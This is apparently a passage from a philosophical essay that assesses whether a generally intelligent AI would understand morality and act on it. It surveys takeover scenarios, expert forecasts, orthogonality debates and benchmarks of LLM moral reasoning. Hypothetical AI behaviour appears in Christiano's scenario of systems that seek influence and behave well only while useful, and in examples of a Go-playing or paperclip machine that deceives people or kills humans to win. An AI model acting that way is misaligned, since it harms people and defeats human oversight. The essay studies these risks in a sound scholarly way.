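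In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways in which people could lose control without a sudden jump. In the first, AI becomes much better at achieving what people can measure than what they care about. A police force might use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, which is easier to measure than the number of crimes committed. If businesses and governments everywhere did the same, their figures could keep improving while people gradually lost the ability to steer society towards anything else.

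In the second version, some systems come to seek influence because training happened to reward behaviour that gained it. They behave well while this is useful to them. Then a war or some other crisis makes many automated systems fail at once, and people can't regain control. The loss of control may be quick, but it is possible only because people have come to depend on AI over years. Both versions need AI systems that together are competent across much of the economy, though no single system has to be.

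Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues go further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describing a danger that doesn't require any AI to seek power. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did nearly all the work, a government could live off taxes on AI companies and would have less reason to listen to its citizens. A company that kept people in charge might lose business to one that didn't. Each step could make sense to whoever took it, so people could lose their influence without anyone wanting that result.

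Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call dangers like this systemic and note that they don't require any single AI to behave badly. This is a difficulty for Adelstein's argument. An AI that manages a pension fund might understand ethics perfectly well, have no terrible goal to reason its way out of, and still add to the problem by doing the job better than a person. It might warn people about where things were heading, but its employer could replace it with a system that gave fewer warnings.

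One reply is that people would have decades to change course. People can hand over a job without losing control for good, and Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only once people have no realistic way to get their influence back. Voters might well insist that humans keep making certain decisions. Kulveit and colleagues worry that votes and strikes would lose their force as governments and employers came to need people less. That seems plausible, but it requires AI to replace people in most kinds of work. This route therefore needs nearly as wide a range of abilities as an explosion would produce, though spread over many systems and many years.

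### People with narrow tools

Misuse requires the least breadth from an AI, because a person supplies the goal and the plan. Grey and Segerie give the examples of AI that helps design pathogens or attack critical infrastructure. With such help, one determined person might do what used to take a team of experts. A program that only predicted which mutations would make a virus spread faster would be as narrow as AlphaGo, but far more dangerous if misused.

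Misuse doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and it may require little autonomy. Moral understanding could help prevent misuse if the system was general enough to recognize what the user was doing and refused to help. A narrow tool can't do that, and a malicious user would look for a system that didn't refuse.

But killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people live all over the world in very different circumstances, so anyone arguing that a disaster would cause extinction has to explain why nobody would stop it or survive it. A terrorist with a narrow tool would struggle to kill everyone, whereas a hostile superintelligence could keep looking for survivors. Adelstein's first premise is therefore more plausible for extinction than for catastrophes in general.

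Forecasters do expect serious harm from AI well short of that. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, gave 70%. The causes they most often had in mind were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. None of these requires superintelligence, but an event that kills 50 people is far less severe than one that kills everyone.

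### Enough breadth for danger but not for ethics

A system whose abilities spread from one domain to more and more others could become capable of causing a catastrophe before it understands morality. Adelstein's argument gives no reason to think a system at that stage would be safe.

Müller and Cannon doubt that such a gap makes sense for an AI that could threaten everyone. They imagine a much-improved AlphaGo that wants only to win. People who fear such a machine suppose it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but couldn't realise that stabbing someone hurts them and that it should therefore avoid doing so. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. This objection is part of their larger argument that no single notion of intelligence supports the usual argument for existential risk.

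But they also suggest that intelligence may lie on a continuum, from finding means to a fixed goal to being able to question any goal. If so, a system partway along could be dangerous without being able to think well about ethics.

How much a dangerous system would need to know about morality depends on how it would do harm. To manipulate millions of people, it would have to predict what they would find cruel or unfair, so it would at least know a great deal about their moral beliefs. It would need to know much less about those beliefs to break into a power grid or design a virus.

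Whether an AI becomes dangerous before it gains moral understanding also depends on how people train it. Language models learn from writing about ethics along with everything else, and today's models can discuss moral questions but couldn't take over the world. They may gain at least some moral understanding before they become dangerous. Danger seems more likely to come first in a system trained only on molecules or computer code. It could also come first in a general model if training on tasks with checkable answers made it superb at hacking while its judgement stayed mediocre.

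### How likely do forecasters think a jump is?

A fast jump could still account for most of the risk if one were very likely. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. They showed about 300 of them an argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and that in less than five years this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance (41–60%) of being broadly correct.

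Grace and colleagues also asked what would happen after "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answers were:

| | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress | 20% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans | 10% | 60% |

The median researcher therefore thought a jump within two years was unlikely. The answers had barely changed since 2016. An older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), found that experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence, which is consistent with anything from an explosion to a slow climb.

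The questions in the 2023 survey start from a machine that outdoes people at everything, much like Good's. They don't cover how long a specialist in coding would take to become good at everything else. Lifland starts much earlier, from the automation of coding, yet his median wait for superintelligence is only two years. So he gives about even odds to a bigger jump than the one the median researcher gave a 10% chance. The definitions differ somewhat, but that can hardly explain such a large disagreement.

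In a smaller survey from August 2025, METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Doubling both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, for example, raises effective compute fourfold. Respondents gave the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would make AI progress about three times as fast.

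The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. A jump to superintelligence before 2029 would presumably require at least a threefold acceleration, so these respondents should think such a jump even less likely, though they could still expect one later.

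The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. They considered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when they assumed that AI progress became three or ten times as fast. So people who agreed about the speed of AI progress could still disagree about whether it would be dangerous.

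All these forecasts deserve some suspicion, partly because AI has already outpaced several of them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarterly set of problems soon after the survey closed. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. About three years later, Alpöge and Claude proved one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, and their proof passed a computer check.

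These mistakes are a reason to expect faster progress than the surveys imply. But computers can check the answers in programming and mathematics, so progress there is weaker evidence that a jump would be general.

The wording of a question can also matter as much as the respondents' beliefs. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that experts have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence. There is no well-tested model to use instead. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has systematically replicated Davidson's influential model of takeoff speed.

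Interviews show the same uncertainty. In 16 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth, yet only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The sample isn't representative, since 182 people were invited and some joined through personal contacts. A fast jump seems a serious possibility, but the evidence doesn't justify treating it as the only scenario that matters.

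### How much of the risk the argument covers

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, with 6 percentage points from fast, general jumps and 4 from slower or narrower routes. If Adelstein's argument halves the risk from jumps, the total falls to 3 + 4 = 7%. Even if the argument removed all the risk from jumps, 4% would remain. In general, the proportional fall in total risk is the share that comes from jumps multiplied by the fraction of that share the argument removes, here 60% × 50% = 30%.

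Adelstein hopes to bring people who are 99% sure of catastrophe down to about 50%. His argument can do this only if nearly all of their 99% comes from the kind of system it covers. If 30% of it came from other routes to catastrophe, halving the rest would leave them at about 64%.

The effect is smaller still on his own later estimates, which are 2.6% for misaligned AI and about 8% for people misusing AI. Halving the 2.6% would lower the total from 10.6% to 9.3%. Even that reduction is larger than the argument from a fast jump supports, because he now thinks an explosion is pretty unlikely, so much of the 2.6% must come from slower routes.

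The routes aren't entirely separate, so the sums are less exact. For example, a superintelligence with good goals might stop terrorists from using narrow tools if it arrived in time. Some of the slower routes also involve systems with very broad abilities. Adelstein's comparisons with human evolution and mathematics could apply to a broad system that took thirty years to develop, as long as general ability includes an understanding of right and wrong.

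## Would a generally intelligent system understand morality?

Adelstein's third premise, that general ability includes moral understanding, rests mainly on two ideas. One is that instrumental rationality is only part of general rationality. The other is that a mind able to discover truths about mathematics and what is possible could also discover moral truths.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

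Müller and Cannon use the first of these ideas to pose a dilemma for people who fear superintelligence. The usual argument, as they reconstruct it, has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Together, these seem to imply that a superintelligence might have goals that lead to human extinction.

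Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. Writers who expect people to lose control imagine a machine that outperforms humans in virtually every domain, which requires general intelligence. When Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding the means to a given goal. The conclusion doesn't follow if the word changes meaning between the premises.

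If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. People can reconsider their goals, and Müller and Cannon think that someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that the goal was a poor one. A machine that outdoes people at everything should be able to do the same. If both premises are instead about instrumental intelligence, the thesis holds, but a machine like AlphaGo, which can't think about anything outside its game, wouldn't get out of control. If it could think more widely, Müller and Cannon see no good reason why it wouldn't also ask whether its goal is worth having.

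They list fourteen thoughts that their much-improved AlphaGo might have. On the usual story, the machine could have only four of them. The table shows those four and four of the other ten.

| Supposedly open to the machine | Supposedly closed to it |
|---|---|
| I can win by robbing a bank and bribing my opponent. | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
| I can't win if someone turns me off. | Some things matter more than my winning at Go. |
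| The more I dominate the world, the better my chances. | Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate rights. |
| I should kill all humans to improve my chances. | Killing all humans is bad, other things being equal. |

The division does look odd, partly because some of the closed thoughts contain an ordinary fact as well as a moral judgement. A machine clever enough to dominate the world would surely know that doing so might make people suffer. Another closed thought, that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, is useful even for winning at Go. The usual story has to exclude only the judgement that suffering counts against a plan, and it isn't obvious that skill at planning brings that judgement.

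### Considering a claim and believing it

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) doubts that there are two kinds of intelligence. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he suggests treating all intelligence as instrumental. Even a machine that considered changing its goal of making paperclips might do so only because the change could lead to more paperclips.

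He also finds an ambiguity in the idea that a thought is "accessible" to a machine. In the weak sense, the machine can think about whether a claim is true. In the strong sense, it can also conclude that the claim is true. Every thought on Müller and Cannon's list is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because people can consider all of them and a superintelligence can by definition do any thinking that people can.

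Strong accessibility is different, as Häggström shows with the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. A more intelligent machine is less likely to reach that conclusion, because intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs. So if a superintelligent Go player never concludes that killing everyone is bad, it doesn't necessarily lack intelligence, because that claim might be false.

Whether it is false depends on what "bad" means. Häggström first takes it to mean bad for the agent's own goal. For a machine that wants only to win at Go, killing everyone isn't bad if it wins the same number of games either way. He then tries meanings that don't depend on the machine's goal. For example, an act might be bad if it breaks more of the Ten Commandments. A clever machine could easily work out that killing everyone is bad in this sense, but it would only have learned something about the Ten Commandments,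 and could still ask why they matter.

If moral realism is true, a generally intelligent system would have more to learn, because there would be a truth about what matters. Häggström points out that the system would also need some way to discover this truth, which realism doesn't guarantee. If both conditions hold, his green-cheese example supports Adelstein's position, because the same ability that stops a machine from believing the moon is made of green cheese would push it towards believing that killing everyone is wrong.

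Dung defends the orthogonality thesis, but he argues that because it is about goals, it allows that a superintelligence might have to be the best at working out what it ought to do and at writing ethics papers. He discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. If so, engineers couldn't easily build a system with only one of these abilities. But Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, and, as Chalmers warned, machines may have one ability without the other even if the two go together in human brains.

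### Coherent but mistaken

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who agrees with Adelstein about moral realism, raised a more serious objection to his view in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay by Bentham's Bulldog. Chappell distinguishes procedural rationality, which includes weighing evidence and avoiding contradictions, from substantive rationality, which means responding correctly to the reasons there are. He compares the first to intelligence and the second to wisdom, and argues that an agent could have any amount of procedural rationality and still be badly wrong about what matters.

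Parfit, for example, imagines a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man knows that an operation will hurt far more on Tuesday than on Wednesday, that he will be the one who suffers, and that "Tuesday" is an arbitrary label. He makes no factual mistake and needn't contradict himself, but he still chooses the Tuesday operation. Another commenter adds that Adelstein's argument is therefore circular. Parfit shows that the preference is irrational, but Adelstein can conclude that a very intelligent machine wouldn't have it only by assuming that intelligence brings this kind of rationality.

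Chappell pictures all possible beliefs as a spider web with many centres, each a set of beliefs that is as coherent and defensible as possible. Reasoning takes a thinker along a strand towards one of these centres. Only one centre is true, and no neutral feature distinguishes it from the others. A thinker that started at a random point would probably never reach the true centre, however well it reasoned.

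The comment draws on Chappell's earlier paper, *Knowing What Matters* (2012), in which he imagines aliens who think that pain is good in itself. Their outlook is consistent, and they find it bizarre that anyone could deny something so obvious. Chappell still thinks that people can know that pain is bad if they start with the right kind of psychology, even though they can't prove it to the aliens without assuming something the aliens reject. He thinks that people are lucky to have such a psychology, but that this luck doesn't make their judgements unreliable.

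Chappell compares this to the problem of induction. Someone could take every past sunrise as evidence that the sun won't rise tomorrow, and there would be no neutral way to argue him out of it. Few people lose confidence in induction as a result, so Chappell sees no reason to lose confidence in morality.

The comparison is less reassuring for AI. Training would correct a machine that expected the future to be unlike the past, because its predictions would be terrible. But a machine that thought pain was good could still excel at chemistry, mathematics and AI research, so ordinary training in those subjects would not correct that belief.

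Adelstein replied to Chappell that reasoning both makes existing beliefs coherent and lets people grasp new, deep truths. Someone who saw nothing wrong with ignoring pain on Tuesdays could realize the mistake by reflecting on it. He also asked whether an arbitrarily smart agent could remain ignorant of truths about what is possible. Chappell answered that it might not be able to, if false views about possibility turn out to be incoherent, but that false moral views don't seem incoherent. He added that plenty of smart philosophers hold misguided views.

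It is hard to decide between these views by looking at people. Someone who changes her mind about slavery may have grasped a new truth, or she may have noticed that slavery conflicts with her existing belief that suffering is bad. Philosophers also disagree about the distinction itself. Singh, in *Rationality Reunified*, notes that on some views there is only one kind of rationality. If that is right, the man who ignores Tuesdays may be irrational in the same way as a man who contradicts himself. Adelstein would still need a reason to think that AI training produces all of this single rationality.

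He has since moved some way towards Chappell. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, written as Bentham's Bulldog, he accepts that reflection might only make a system's beliefs consistent, in which case a system with the wrong starting points would stay wrong. He could "see things going either way" on whether a superintelligence would automatically be superb at philosophy. He is about 60% confident that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. That figure includes deliberate efforts to build such AI, so his probability that an intelligence explosion would bring those answers by itself should be lower.

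He also partly answers the spider web example by pointing out that language models don't start from a random place. They learn from human writing and will probably pick up many human intuitions. Present models' answers already reflect the view that pointless, intense pain is bad. This is a good reason for hope, but it differs from the argument from general ability because the moral understanding would come from what people wrote. A system that learned mainly from games, proofs and laboratory data might be just as intelligent and lack that understanding.

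### If there are no moral truths

Moral realism is respectable but far from settled. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of philosophers who specialise in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards it, and about 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. If realism is false, the effect on Adelstein's third premise depends on which view replaces it.

If moral truths are truths about what people would value after careful reflection, a machine could learn about morality by studying people. This might be easier than discovering truths that don't depend on anyone. Bentham's Bulldog makes this point, saying that one can check what people would care about in different circumstances. In practice one could check only some of this, since it isn't possible to have a whole population reflect for centuries.

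Other views are worse for the argument. The philosopher Sharon Street, whose position Chappell criticises, holds that what an agent ought to do follows from its own deepest commitments. Her examples include a perfectly coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty. If Street is right, a paperclip maximiser that reasoned flawlessly might correctly conclude that it ought to make paperclips.

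Müller and Cannon consider the still simpler view that any goal is as good as any other. On this view, the orthogonality thesis would hold even for general intelligence, because reflection could never show that a goal was bad. But they think people who warn about extinction would then have to admit that extinction is bad only according to their own ethics, and that they could not discuss the matter with anyone who disagreed. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he is very sceptical of moral realism and still argues about ethics almost every day.

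Learning more might improve a machine's values even if there are no moral truths. Brendan Mooney, an anti-realist who commented on Bentham's Bulldog's essay, gives the example of a person who learns to imagine vividly what it is like to be a slave. That person will probably become less willing to support slavery, because humans tend to respond to such knowledge with sympathy. A machine might do the same if engineers built it the right way.

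But Mooney doubts that intelligence makes much difference to a question as basic as whether to turn everyone into paperclips, because even a very ignorant person would probably already know all the relevant facts. Their answer would depend on whether they had the right values.

Moral truths, if they exist, might not favour humans either. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom in which only pleasure matters morally. A superintelligence that understood and acted on this would have reason to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human brains. Bostrom suggested giving up nearly the whole accessible universe for this purpose and keeping the Milky Way for people. Adelstein accepts the implication more readily, writing that if it really is best for the machine to kill everyone, then it should. His third premise could therefore be true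 without making anyone safer.

### Is ethics like mathematics?

Ethics resembles mathematics in needing few experiments, so Bentham's Bulldog expects philosophy to progress quickly during an intelligence explosion, while research that depends on the physical world has to wait for results. But thinking quickly is only useful if there is some way to tell good answers from bad ones.

Once mathematicians agree on their axioms, they can check a proof line by line, and a program such as Lean can do it for them. In ethics, much of the disagreement is about the axioms. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a society's preferences and those of its members all satisfy certain conditions of rationality, and society never goes against what everyone prefers, then what is best for society is a weighted sum of what is best for each person. A computer can check the proof, but that doesn't show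 whether we should accept the theorem's conditions, and philosophers who dislike the conclusion usually reject one of them.

A machine would also notice its mathematical mistakes, because if it gets its calculus wrong, its rockets miss and its bridges fall down. It therefore has a reason to correct them whatever its goals are. But a machine that is wrong about whether suffering matters may find that all its plans still work. Adelstein is probably right that a machine able to take over the world would know calculus, but the reason he is right doesn't apply to ethics.

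He could reply that humans know things that nobody can check. One of his examples is that the universe is billions of years old and didn't appear five minutes ago with fake evidence of its age. Evolution didn't select people for answering that question correctly, but they do, presumably because the habits of thought that work on checkable questions also work on this one. The same habits might work in ethics. They clearly help people notice inconsistencies and special pleading, though it is less clear that a preference for simple theories that fit the data would lead anyone to conclude that pain is bad.

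The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a way to use this idea. Adelstein considers Shulman's plan arguably the most promising one for AI philosophy. Engineers would train several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways. Some might trust intuitions more, for example, while others might give more weight to simplicity. The engineers would test which system did best on questions with checkable answers, then ask that system about ethics.

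A reader of the essay on Forethought's website objects that the best way to reason about checkable questions may not work best for questions that can't be checked. Someone suggests also testing the systems on philosophical questions whose answers people are already confident about. This seems sensible, but people would then be supplying some of the moral starting points, as Chappell would say they must.

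Another reader thinks the contrast between ethics and science is exaggerated, because evidence can make a claim more or less likely even if nobody can ever verify it. For example, nobody will observe a star that has passed beyond the edge of the visible universe, but well-tested physics gives excellent reasons to think it is still there. The reader believes moral progress happens in much the same way. This is plausible for moral questions that depend on facts, such as whether a harsh punishment deters crime or whether fish feel pain. But it is hard to see what observation would be evidence that a fish's pain matters.

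### Testing moral judgement in language models

In 2023, Adelstein had little evidence to cite beyond GPT-4's ability to discuss morality as coherently as it discussed anything else. Researchers have since tested much newer models to see whether the models can both identify what matters in a situation and discuss it.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared six models with people who had no training in philosophy. Both the models and the people read short moral dilemmas, listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, explained why they mattered, reached a verdict and noted what further information would help. A separate group of 590 non-experts then compared pairs of answers. On twelve dilemmas from earlier studies, no model did significantly worse than the people at any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better at four.

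The models' advantages were modest. GPT-4o's largest lead, in identifying the relevant features, means judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. The models might also have seen these published dilemmas in training. But they faced fairly strong competition, since the researchers had picked the best of four to six human answers to each dilemma.

Published dilemmas leave out irrelevant details, so the writer has already done part of the moral reasoning by selecting what is relevant. Kilov and colleagues therefore wrote twelve new scenarios in which the relevant features were buried among irrelevant details. Several of the models now did significantly worse than the human respondents at finding the relevant features.

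Irrelevant material can also change a model's judgements. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes experiments that added irrelevant emotional text to the prompt. Sad or unpleasant text made the models less likely to choose helpful behaviour, and pleasant text made them more likely to. Some judgements shifted by over 30%, and the text had an effect even in cases where the right answer was fairly obvious. Psychologists have reported similar effects in people, who may judge differently when they can smell cinnamon rolls, but one would hope that a system supposed to reason its way to the moral truth would be less easily swayed.

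*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from eight newer models and 1,000 cases. The researchers asked each model to list the morally relevant features of a case, then added an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history and asked again. The number of features listed often changed, but their meaning stayed much the same.

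Kilov and colleagues only had to compare a model's two answers with each other, so they didn't need an agreed answer key for ethics, which doesn't exist, or human judges, who are expensive. They also avoided using one AI to mark another, which assumes that the marker already has the ability being tested. But a model that was consistently wrong would also pass, so they rely on earlier studies to show that models do well on the uncluttered cases. They didn't test whether a model's verdict stayed the same. A model might list the same considerations after reading a sad story but weigh them differently, so the two sets of findings may both be right.

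The largest disagreement concerns *MoReBench* (2025), a set of 1,000 dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis should include. Leading models' answers typically satisfied only about 60% to 75% of the checklists. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these scores make the models look worse than they are, because a good answer doesn't mention everything relevant and the philosophers and models had different tasks. So they asked models to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the philosophers' checklists the models' checklists covered.

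| Model | Score for an ordinary answer | Coverage by the model's own checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The models' checklists also contained many points that the philosophers left out. Adding up the comparisons for eleven models on 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's. Many of the models' extra points were about how to conduct the analysis, such as separating facts from assumptions, and Zhu and Lazar concede that some of these may not count as moral considerations. The models and philosophers were about even on points about consequences and harm.

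They then had GPT-5.4 look for items in the philosophers' checklists that were too specific to be fair, and another model reviewed its changes. Together the models rewrote 44% of the items, and the average score for ordinary answers, which another AI marked, rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Some of the original items did demand several things at once, contrary to the benchmark's instructions. Still, we should expect AI to score higher after an AI has made the checklists less demanding.

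The results for small models are the most relevant to an intelligence explosion. LLaMA 3.2 3B is tiny by current standards and far worse than GPT-5.4 at mathematics or programming, but its checklists covered nearly as much of what the philosophers wrote as GPT-5.4's did. Qwen 3.5 9B, another small model, scored 72.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 70.2% on the ordinary answers to the full set of 500 public dilemmas, graded with the original checklists.

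Adelstein's argument depends on moral understanding growing with general ability, and on this test it barely does. One explanation is that models learn the common moral considerations early, from ordinary text, and that the test is too easy to reveal further differences. Zhu and Lazar say that checklists can't properly test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations behind it. Greater intelligence might well help models with this more demanding kind of understanding, but the test provides little evidence that the leading models have it.

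Seth Lazar co-wrote the two papers with hopeful conclusions and the 2025 paper with gloomier ones, so the difference isn't simply a dispute between rival camps. The models had improved and the tests had changed in the meantime, and it is hard to say how much each contributed to the difference. Adelstein estimates that current AI answers philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students, which seems compatible with all of these studies.

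### Knowing what people think is right

Most of these tests measure agreement with people, directly or indirectly. Kilov and colleagues compare ethics with mathematics to explain why agreement may not be enough. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would know a lot about people but would not be good at mathematics. It would sometimes say that division always makes numbers smaller, because many people believe that.

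In ethics the difference is harder to see, because there is no separate set of correct answers to check against. Suppose engineers trained a language model only on writing from ancient Greece and Rome, where few writers objected to slavery. The model could become very good at predicting what educated Romans would call just. If Adelstein is right about general reasoning, a sufficiently intelligent version should work out that slavery is wrong despite its training. Chappell would expect the result to depend on whether the model had picked up other beliefs, such as that the suffering of strangers matters, from which it could infer that slavery is wrong.

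It is hard to tell whether present models understand morality. Their training data includes the arguments against slavery, modern moral philosophy, and many discussions of why an AI shouldn't turn people into paperclips. When a model gives the right answer, it may have understood the reasons, or it may have learned which answer people approve of. Good performance on new cases is some evidence of understanding, because the model can't simply repeat an answer from its training data. But someone who had thoroughly learned other people's moral outlook could also apply it to new cases.

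A machine may not need to discover any moral truth that people have missed to recognize that the most dramatic catastrophes would be wrong. Thoughtful people agree that it would be wrong to kill everyone to make paperclips, and a machine with equally good judgment would agree. In this modest sense, Adelstein's third premise is quite likely to hold for systems that learn from human writing. It is much less secure for questions on which thoughtful people disagree, such as whether a vast number of happy machines would be worth more than the people they replaced. A superintelligence might well have to answer such questions, and agreement with present opinion would not show that its answer was right.

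The modest sense also leaves open whether the machine thinks it has to act on its own moral judgements. An anthropologist may know a religion's rules better than most believers. She can explain the reasons behind each rule and say correctly how it applies to a case nobody has met before, without ever thinking she has to follow it.

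## Would a system that understood morality act on it?

The anthropologist can ignore the rules she studies because she doesn't believe in the religion. That reason doesn't apply to the machine Adelstein has in mind, which has correctly concluded that killing everyone is wrong. His fourth premise is that a rational system acts on what it understands.

People often fail to act on their moral judgements. A woman may be sure that she ought to visit her lonely uncle and stay at home anyway, but she probably feels guilty, so the judgement has some influence on her. The more extreme worry about AI is that a machine whose only goal had ever been to make paperclips might reach the right moral conclusion, explain it well, and carry on making paperclips because the conclusion didn't motivate it at all.

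### The man who ignores Tuesdays

On Hume's view, a belief moves people to act only with the help of a desire they already have. If so, learning that suffering is bad wouldn't change how a machine acted unless it already wanted to prevent suffering. Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, replies with Parfit's example of Future Tuesday Indifference, in which a man doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays.

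When a Tuesday arrives, the man minds pain as much as anyone does, so he would presumably regret having chosen the more painful operation. Parfit thought the man's preference was irrational, since the day of the week is no reason to choose the worse pain. He used the example to argue against the view that being rational only means acting consistently on whatever one wants. The man meets that standard, so if he is still irrational, the view is false.

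Adelstein infers that a fully rational person would drop the preference even if doing so served no other desire, and that a fully rational machine would give up paperclips in the same way. But the man makes no factual mistake, so new information wouldn't change his preference, and it isn't clear that faster or deeper thinking would either. The example therefore gives no evidence that intelligence removes irrational preferences.

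The difficulty arises partly because "rational" can mean two things. When Adelstein discusses clever psychopaths, he says that most humans suffer from akrasia, or weakness of will, and that fully rational AIs would not. If full rationality includes acting on one's moral judgements, his fourth premise is true by definition. But then an intelligence explosion has to produce full rationality in this sense, and skill at chemistry or AI research is little evidence that it would. If "rational" only means good at reasoning, an explosion might well produce a rational machine, but the fourth premise still needs an argument.

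Bostrom raised the further problem that even if beliefs alone can motivate an agent, a strong enough desire might override them. Adelstein replies that developers train modern AI and see what desires develop, rather than writing them in. Adelstein adds that people do overcome strong built-in desires by reflecting on them, as when someone who thought an act was wrong merely because it disgusted her changes her mind.

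The first answer makes it less likely that anyone would deliberately give a machine an unshakeable love of paperclips, but training might still produce a strong and strange desire by accident. As for disgust, people who reason their way out of it usually also care about something else, such as fairness or other people's happiness, and reflection helps them see that their disgust conflicts with it. A machine that cared about only one thing would have no such conflict to notice.

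### Professors and psychopaths

Aaronson finds the usual story about the paperclip machine hard to believe for a different reason. In a passage that Adelstein quotes, he points out that the machine is supposed to have mastered moral philosophy better than any human, because this helps it deceive people. Yet it never uses that learning to question its instruction to make paperclips. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial.

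He also appeals to history. He thinks Nazi Germany's professors, despite their impressive titles, were mostly second-rate and resented better colleagues, such as Max Planck and David Hilbert, who found Hitler's ideology contemptible. He mentions the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as exceptions. This is thin evidence, since it rests on a handful of famous names and people might have supported or opposed the Nazis for many other reasons. Even if cleverer professors did tend to have better politics, they had all started out with ordinary human feelings.

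A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay explains that those feelings matter because education improves people by helping them act on good values they already have. A child who learns that stealing hurts its victims may stop, because she already dislikes hurting people. A psychopath who learned the same fact would carry on stealing. A less intelligent paperclip maximiser could also learn a lot from a more intelligent one, such as that human bodies contain atoms it could use.

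Adelstein replied that becoming smarter also changes people's values. This may well be true of people, but it is hard to separate from the commenter's explanation, because nearly everyone whose values have improved already had some sympathy for others.

Psychopaths seem to be a counterexample to the fourth premise. Another commenter argues that they may know perfectly well which moral norms are true and not care. So even if there are moral truths, the claim that knowing them is motivating is a further premise. Adelstein agreed and said he had defended this premise elsewhere.

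In the essay itself, Adelstein says that clever psychopaths at least care about their own suffering. A machine that got only that far would pursue its own pleasure, and he thinks this might be good for the world overall if the machine became happy enough. But humans might not survive, because a machine that wants as much pleasure as possible for itself could have just as much use for the atoms in their bodies as one that wants paperclips. Adelstein expects the machine to go on to see that the difference between itself and others is arbitrary, as Parfit argued, but he grants that this requires following a complex argument and then acting on it.

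However, psychopaths may be a poor guide to superintelligence if Railton is right that becoming responsive to evidence and becoming responsive to ethical considerations depend on each other. We should then expect psychopaths to have the cognitive deficits that psychologists find in them, and a system without such deficits would normally be moral too. Dung notes that Railton claims only that superintelligences may have a strong tendency to be moral, not that every possible one would be.

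If being "responsive" to suffering means only noticing it and reasoning well about it, Railton's hypothesis would support Adelstein's third premise, about moral understanding, but not his fourth. Dung reads the hypothesis roughly this way in his reply, since he takes the orthogonality thesis to be about what a system wants, not how well it reasons.

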